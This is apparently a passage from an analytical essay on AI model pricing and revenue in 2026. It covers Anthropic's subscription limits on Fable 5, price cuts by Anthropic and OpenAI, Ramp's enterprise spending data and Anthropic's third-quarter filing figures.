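Anthropic restricted Fable 5 on its subscription plans because it was unsure how much computing capacity the model would need. It changed the rules several times in six weeks.

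| Period in 2026 | Max and Team Premium | Pro and Team Standard |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Included | Included |
| July 1 to 19 | Up to half of the weekly limit | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| From July 20 | Up to half of a smaller weekly limit | Pay by the token, after a one-time $100 credit |

Anthropic originally planned to end included access to Fable 5 after June 22. It moved the date to July 7 when the model returned, and later to July 19, an extension that Willison (2026) attributed to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. Access on the more expensive plans then became permanent, but The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* pointed out that the regular limits fell by a third on the same day, when a temporary increase ended. These subscribers could therefore use a third less of Fable 5 without paying extra. For Pro subscribers, the $100 credit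 would cover about eleven programming tasks, based on Fable 5's average cost per task on CursorBench at the default effort setting.

Opus 5 was released four days after these changes. It was the default model on Max and the strongest model included in Pro. Pro subscribers, whose plan had just stopped including Fable 5, could now use a model of similar ability at no extra charge.

This must have affected what subscribers used, but it had little direct effect on what businesses spent under per-token pricing. Pro and Max are consumer plans. Companies that connect their own software to Claude choose which model to use, and the subscription limits on Fable 5 did not apply to them or to usage-based Enterprise plans.

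The limits may even have raised Fable 5's measured share. Opus 5 use within a plan's limits did not count as token spending, but subscribers who kept using Fable 5 beyond those limits had to buy usage credits. Ramp does not say whether its software records these credits by model, but if it does, Fable 5's credits add to its share.

Indirect effects are harder to rule out. Programmers who got used to Opus 5 on their own subscriptions may have chosen it at work too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that on Team and Enterprise plans, an owner decides which models employees can use. One cautious owner could therefore keep Fable 5 from a whole company.

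### How to separate these causes from price

Opus 5 gave companies a lower price, fewer interruptions, no retention rule and easier access through subscriptions, all on the same day. If a company moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 that week, its billing records can't show which of these differences led to the switch.

The launch of Fable 5.1 on September 1 doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes cheaper cache reads, a temporary zero-data-retention option for eligible customers, and cybersecurity classifiers that intervene about 60 percent less often per Claude Code session. The new model also performed better, so a rise in spending on it could have come from any of these changes.

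Comparing Fable 5's share across groups of customers would be more informative. Consulting and accounting firms without zero retention had little reason to worry about the data rule, and Mercor's results suggest that the classifiers rarely interrupted their kind of work. If Fable 5's share was just as low among these firms as among software companies and banks, the classifiers and the data rule probably did not matter much. A higher share would suggest that they did. The comparison would be imperfect, because consulting firms may also need the strongest model less than software companies do.

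Anthropic released the looser biology classifier first to customers who used Claude directly, and later to those who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Fable 5's list price did not change during that time. If health companies that bought directly started using Fable 5 more while similar companies on the cloud services did not, the difference would show how much the old classifier had discouraged use.

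Zero retention allows a similar test, because Anthropic offered it only to eligible organizations, while everyone paid the same list prices. If use of Fable models rose more among those organizations than among companies that had never had zero retention, the difference would estimate how much the rule had reduced use. Anthropic has the records for this comparison, but Ramp would need to know its customers' retention settings as well as their token bills.

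Measuring the effect of price alone would require similar customers to pay different prices for the same model. Negotiated discounts offer a poor comparison because the companies that get them usually already buy the most. Anthropic could get a much clearer answer by temporarily discounting a Fable model for randomly chosen customers while leaving the classifiers and data rules unchanged.

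## How price cuts affected revenue and the case for flagship models

Fable 5's low share of spending led analysts to ask in August 2026 whether AI companies could still recover the cost of training their most expensive models. OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices across their ranges over the following months. By October, businesses on Ramp were paying far less per token than in the spring, but they used so many more tokens that their total AI spending reached a new peak. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, about a third of the previous quarter's growth rate. Price cuts account for only a small part of that slowdown.

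### The argument in August

An AI company pays for training before it sells a single token. It gets the money back only if

(price per token − cost of running the model per token) × tokens sold

exceeds the training cost before a newer model takes over. Fable 5 had less than three months, including its 18 days off the market, before Fable 5.1 replaced it.

Kharazian made the most detailed case in Ramp's August letter. He called Fable 5 the best model on the market and argued that its weak sales showed a new upper limit on what businesses would pay for AI. To sell the next flagship, a company would have to improve on Fable 5 and stay well ahead of competitors. He thought companies were increasingly unable to do this because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a few months behind. He also expected growth to become harder. New businesses were adopting AI more slowly,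 so more of the growth had to come from companies that already spent heavily, and those companies were buying more from open-weight providers.

The claim that token prices have an upper limit is the weakest part of this argument. Fable 5 was sold at only one price, and its classifiers and data rule put off some customers who might have paid it. A limit on token prices also doesn't necessarily limit a company's total bill. Among the top 1 percent of businesses on Ramp, median AI spending per employee rose from about $8,000 in July to $10,200 in October.

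Miles Clements, a partner at the venture capital firm Accel, told the Financial Times that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier" and that the period in which customers chose only the strongest models "was not a durable era". Accel had invested nearly $1 billion in Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026), so Clements had no obvious reason to talk down its flagship. But he was describing what customers need, and an investor can believe this and still expect Anthropic to make plenty of money from Opus. The newspaper drew a broader conclusion in a passage that Nusca quoted, writing that the shift, if it lasted, could "radically alter the business model of frontier labs", which had put most of their development money into ever larger models.

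The developer Drew Breunig expected the change to last. In *Fable & The End of the Free Lunch* (2026), he doubted that falling prices would bring all work back to the largest models, because the same savings make smaller models cheaper too. His own work shows how a flagship model can be valuable even if customers buy few of its tokens. He often worked out a design with Fable, then had GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that cost about a ninth as much, produce the code from a written brief.

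Hammond reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue for July was $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month, which suggests roughly $11 billion for July and August together. If Fable 5's share of that revenue matched its 11.4 percent share in Ramp's sample, it earned about $1.3 billion in those two months. If it matched the one-third share in Vantage's sample, it earned about $3.6 billion. Sales of Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, would also count towards recovering the training cost. These estimates are not enough to determine whether the model recovered that cost, because Anthropic's spending on training it is unknown and some of the revenue went on running it.

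### Who cut what

The cheapest models had by far the largest price cuts.

| When (2026) | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20% cheaper, at $4 for input and $20 for output |
| By early September | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% cheaper than at launch |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Cache reads 75% cheaper, base price unchanged |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20, 20% less than Opus 5 |
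| October | Haiku 5.5 | 90% cheaper |
| November | Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40, 20% less than Fable 5.1 |

Before its price cut, Sol cost $5 and $25, the same as Opus 5. OpenAI's cut made Sol a fifth cheaper than Opus 5, and Anthropic matched the new price about four weeks later with Opus 5.5.

Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's list price, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported, but agents cost less to run on it. An agent session with a million tokens of input, nine tenths of it read from the cache, and 15,000 tokens of output cost $2.90 on Fable 5, $1.45 on Opus 5 and, if storing text in the cache still cost the same, about $2.23 on Fable 5.1. For this kind of work, Anthropic had reduced Fable's price from twice that of Opus 5 to about one and a half times, without changing the prices that most comparisons quote.

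Anthropic said a task cost about 40 percent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. The lower list price accounts for only half of this saving, so the new model must also have used about a quarter fewer tokens, or a cheaper mix of them. A customer who moved the same work from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would pay 40 percent less, and Anthropic would need about two thirds more work from that customer to earn the same revenue.

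OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that Luna, at the bottom of the price range, had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, described Anthropic's 90 percent cut on Haiku as a move to match Luna. If that cut applied to Haiku's list price, the ratio of Fable's price to Haiku's had grown about eightfold by November. Competition had so far lowered the prices of cheap models much more than those of flagships.

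The industry analyst Nick Patience argued in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open-weight models can set prices without winning market share. Luna's price cut fits his argument, since only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp used platforms that provide such models. But Anthropic cut Haiku's price in response to OpenAI, and the two companies might have cut prices to compete with each other even without open-weight rivals.

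### What businesses paid per token

Ramp tracks the effective price, which is total spending divided by total tokens. It peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March and had fallen 41 percent, to $0.68, by early September. It falls when AI companies cut prices or when customers choose cheaper models or reuse more cached text. Kharazian told Roytburg that both price cuts and cheaper choices had contributed.

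Roytburg's article links a rise in Anthropic's effective price to the launch of Fable 5, which it wrongly dates to March. The model came out in June, so it cannot explain the March peak.

The table covers the two companies from August onward. Ramp did not publish the figures in the first row, but they follow from the percentage changes in Roytburg's article.

| Effective price per million tokens | OpenAI | Anthropic | Overall |
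|---|---|---|---|
| August 1 | about $0.77 | about $1.15 | not given |
| Early September | $0.48 | $0.90 | $0.68 |
| Week ending September 25 | $0.80 | $0.73 | $0.76 |
| Week ending October 23 | $0.46 | $0.61 | $0.56 |

Anthropic's effective price fell 22 percent in August and early September, before Opus 5.5 came out and only days after the cut in Fable's cache price. Customers leaving Fable 5 for Opus 5 can explain only a small part of the drop. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of Anthropic's tokens, at about twice the average price of its other models. If all that work had moved to models at that average price, the effective price would have fallen by about 6 percent. Most of the drop must have come from other changes, such as more use of Sonnet, more caching or larger discounts.

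From June to September, Anthropic's effective price stayed at or above about $0.90. In September, Kharazian saw this as a sign of pricing power, though he thought the advantage was weakening. By late October, the price had fallen by a third.

OpenAI's price rose by two thirds during September and then fell back. Its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, probably pushed up the effective price, as new flagships had done before, including Sol in July. Ramp may also have revised its data between the two publications. The temporary rise makes late September a poor starting point for measuring how fast prices fell.

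### Frontier models' shares of tokens and spending

Kharazian cited the fall in frontier models' share of tokens, from 53 percent in August to 45 percent in early September, as further support for his argument. Two months later, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that their share of spending had risen from 67.7 to 69.5 percent in October. The two results are compatible because they use different measures and cover different months.

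Using the early September token share and the 67.7 percent spending share, an average frontier token cost about

(67.7 ÷ 45) ÷ (32.3 ÷ 55) ≈ 2.6

times as much as an average token from other models. At the same ratio, frontier models would reach 69.5 percent of spending with 47 percent of tokens, so businesses may have used them slightly more in October. But if their token share stayed at 45 percent, a price ratio of 2.8 would have had the same result. The large cuts on the cheapest models could have raised the ratio that much without any increase in the use of frontier models.

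Frontier models did better in dollars in October than one would expect from the August argument. Token spending grew by 0.5 percent at Anthropic and 2.1 percent at OpenAI. If total token spending grew at a rate between these, spending on frontier models rose by 3 to 5 percent, and spending on other models fell by 4 or 5 percent.

Neither series shows whether customers were giving up Fable for Opus, because Ramp counts both as frontier models. Suppose a company spends $100 on Fable 5 and $50 on Sonnet, so its frontier share of spending is 67 percent. If it moves the Fable work to Opus 5 and uses the same number of tokens, that work costs $50 and the frontier share of spending falls to 50 percent, while the frontier share of tokens stays the same. The effect on spending across Ramp's whole sample would be much smaller, since Fable 5 was a small part of the total, and a successful launch by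 OpenAI could easily hide it. Ramp's October group also includes Astra.

### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic disclosed its accounts as it prepared to sell shares on the stock market. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The figures in the table come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), published by Fortune.

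| | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Anthropic stated that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts had offset about $600 million of the growth from higher usage. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47, assuming customers had used as much at the higher prices. That is still far below 144 percent, so most of the slowdown had other causes.

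The $600 million is small compared with the fall in Ramp's effective price because it measures something narrower. A customer who moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5 pays half as much per token, even though Anthropic has not cut any price. The filing's description suggests that the $600 million excludes revenue lost this way. Nolan gives no revenue by model, so the size of that loss is unclear.

The quarter also ended too early to show the effect of most of the price cuts. Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter, and the cuts on Haiku and Fable 5.2 came later. In Ramp's July breakdown, Opus models accounted for about 65 percent of the spending on named Anthropic models. If the same share of Anthropic's revenue moved to prices 20 percent lower and usage stayed the same, revenue in a $17.0 billion quarter would fall by about $2.2 billion. The real effect should be smaller,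 because subscription fees do not change with token prices and cheaper tokens encourage more use.

Most of the growth seems to have come before August. If Anthropic earned $5.4 billion in July, it averaged $5.8 billion in August and September, only about 7 percent more. Annualized revenue had grown by 38 percent in the two months from May to July. Companies calculate annualized revenue in different ways, so the figures may be off, but growth clearly slowed. *FT* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times article in the Czech magazine Týden.cz, reports that even July was below investors' expectations.

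Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blamed the models' quality relative to their rivals. He wrote that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Astra was impressive, and that Fable's data retention rule, which the filing discusses, was a problem. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right about Opus 5, it outsold Fable 5 while Anthropic was losing ground to OpenAI.

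OpenAI's results suggest that a flagship can sell well at a lower price. The company's annualized revenue rose 35 percent between the start of July and late August, to more than $40 billion, which Hammond attributed to the launch of GPT-5.6. Sol, the strongest model in that family, cost half as much as Fable 5 even before OpenAI cut its price. Sol's share of Ramp customers' spending at OpenAI was about twice Fable 5's share at Anthropic, though part of that difference may come from Fable 5's access restrictions.

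Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million was close to the $600 million in price reductions, but the similarity is a coincidence. The company mainly blamed computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts that spending at $5 billion. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

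### Whether lower prices bring enough extra use

The most common reply to the August argument is that when tokens get cheaper, businesses use so many more that total spending rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. Fortune (2026) applied the idea to AI in June, noting that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023 while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to work out how much of the extra spending was a response to lower prices.

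In Ramp's weekly data, businesses used 37.1 percent more tokens in the week ending October 23 than in the week ending September 25, and spent 8.9 percent more. The average price per token therefore fell by about 21 percent. Spending rose because usage grew by more than the 26 percent needed to offset the lower price.

But the results depend heavily on which weeks are compared. Combined with the companies' shares of spending, the same data imply that weekly spending rose by 28 percent at Anthropic and fell by about 13 percent at OpenAI. For October as a whole, Kharazian reported growth of 0.5 percent at Anthropic and 2.1 percent at OpenAI. The September week, when OpenAI's effective price was unusually high, evidently wasn't typical.

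The monthly figures are more reliable and less encouraging for the AI companies. Total AI spending rose 1.65 percent in October, but October has one more day than September, so average daily spending fell by about 1.6 percent. Increased use roughly made up for lower prices.

An AI company's profits can fall even when its revenue is constant, because selling more tokens for the same money takes more computing power unless its models become cheaper to run. Anthropic had a small version of this problem in the third quarter. Its adjusted profit, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charge, rose slightly but fell as a share of revenue, largely because of the expensive short-term capacity.

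The research company SemiAnalysis concluded that business use of AI could still grow a great deal. It based this on its conversations with large companies and on Ramp data in which the 99th percentile of customers spent almost $90,000 a year per employee and the median customer spent $136. By October the median had risen 44 percent, to $16.32 a month or about $196 a year. That is only $60 more per employee, and Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses still provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from companies.

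Growth outside software development may also do little for sales of flagship models. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, down from their summer highs. The share from customer service and support rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian expects these teams to choose fast, cheap models, since answering routine questions rarely requires the strongest one. Lower prices could therefore increase an AI company's total revenue without helping it sell its most expensive model.

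### The August slowdown in spending

Kharazian's September letter reported that the top 1 percent of businesses cut spending per employee by 9.7 percent in August. He suggested the drop could be seasonal, because many engineers take time off in August, and noted similar declines around November and December.

Ramp later revised its August figure to 7 percent above the July figure in the September letter, which removed most of the need to explain the reported fall in spending. Ramp may also have revised July, so this does not prove that spending rose. But late-arriving transactions probably explain the reported fall better than holidays do. The fall was one of the signs of trouble in the September letter, and it now looks like much weaker evidence.

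Holidays may still have slowed Anthropic's growth in August. Separating a seasonal effect from the effects of price cuts and competition would take several years of data. A year earlier, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion a quarter, too small and growing too fast to show how August normally affects it.

### What a flagship earns besides its own sales

A company can also profit from a flagship model that few customers buy. It can use the model in its own research and to train cheaper ones, and the flagship's reputation can attract customers who then choose one of the company's other models.

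The best evidence for the value of flagship models concerns their use in research. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan in the registration statement as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his reading, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. For a company with this plan, a model that makes its researchers faster is worth training even if outside sales are poor. The filing is evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but it does not put a dollar value on Fable 5's contribution.

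A large model can help train a smaller one by writing examples for it to learn from or by grading its answers. If Anthropic used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 this way for Opus 5, part of the larger model's training cost should count as a cost of Opus 5, and customers who moved to Opus 5 were still helping to pay for the larger model. Opus 5 came out six weeks after the larger models, so the timing would have allowed this, but the sales and revenue figures contain no direct evidence of it.

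The evidence that Anthropic's reputation for having the strongest model attracted customers is also mostly circumstantial. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose from 43.5 percent in July to 44.8 percent in October, although few of them spent much on Fable. Some may have come because of that reputation, but they may equally have come for Claude Code or Opus, and the data don't include their reasons.

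Anthropic can also pay for training with investors' money while it waits for these benefits. On November 17, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, more than three times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The money would give Anthropic time to train several more flagships, but shareholders would eventually expect revenue from customers to cover the cost.
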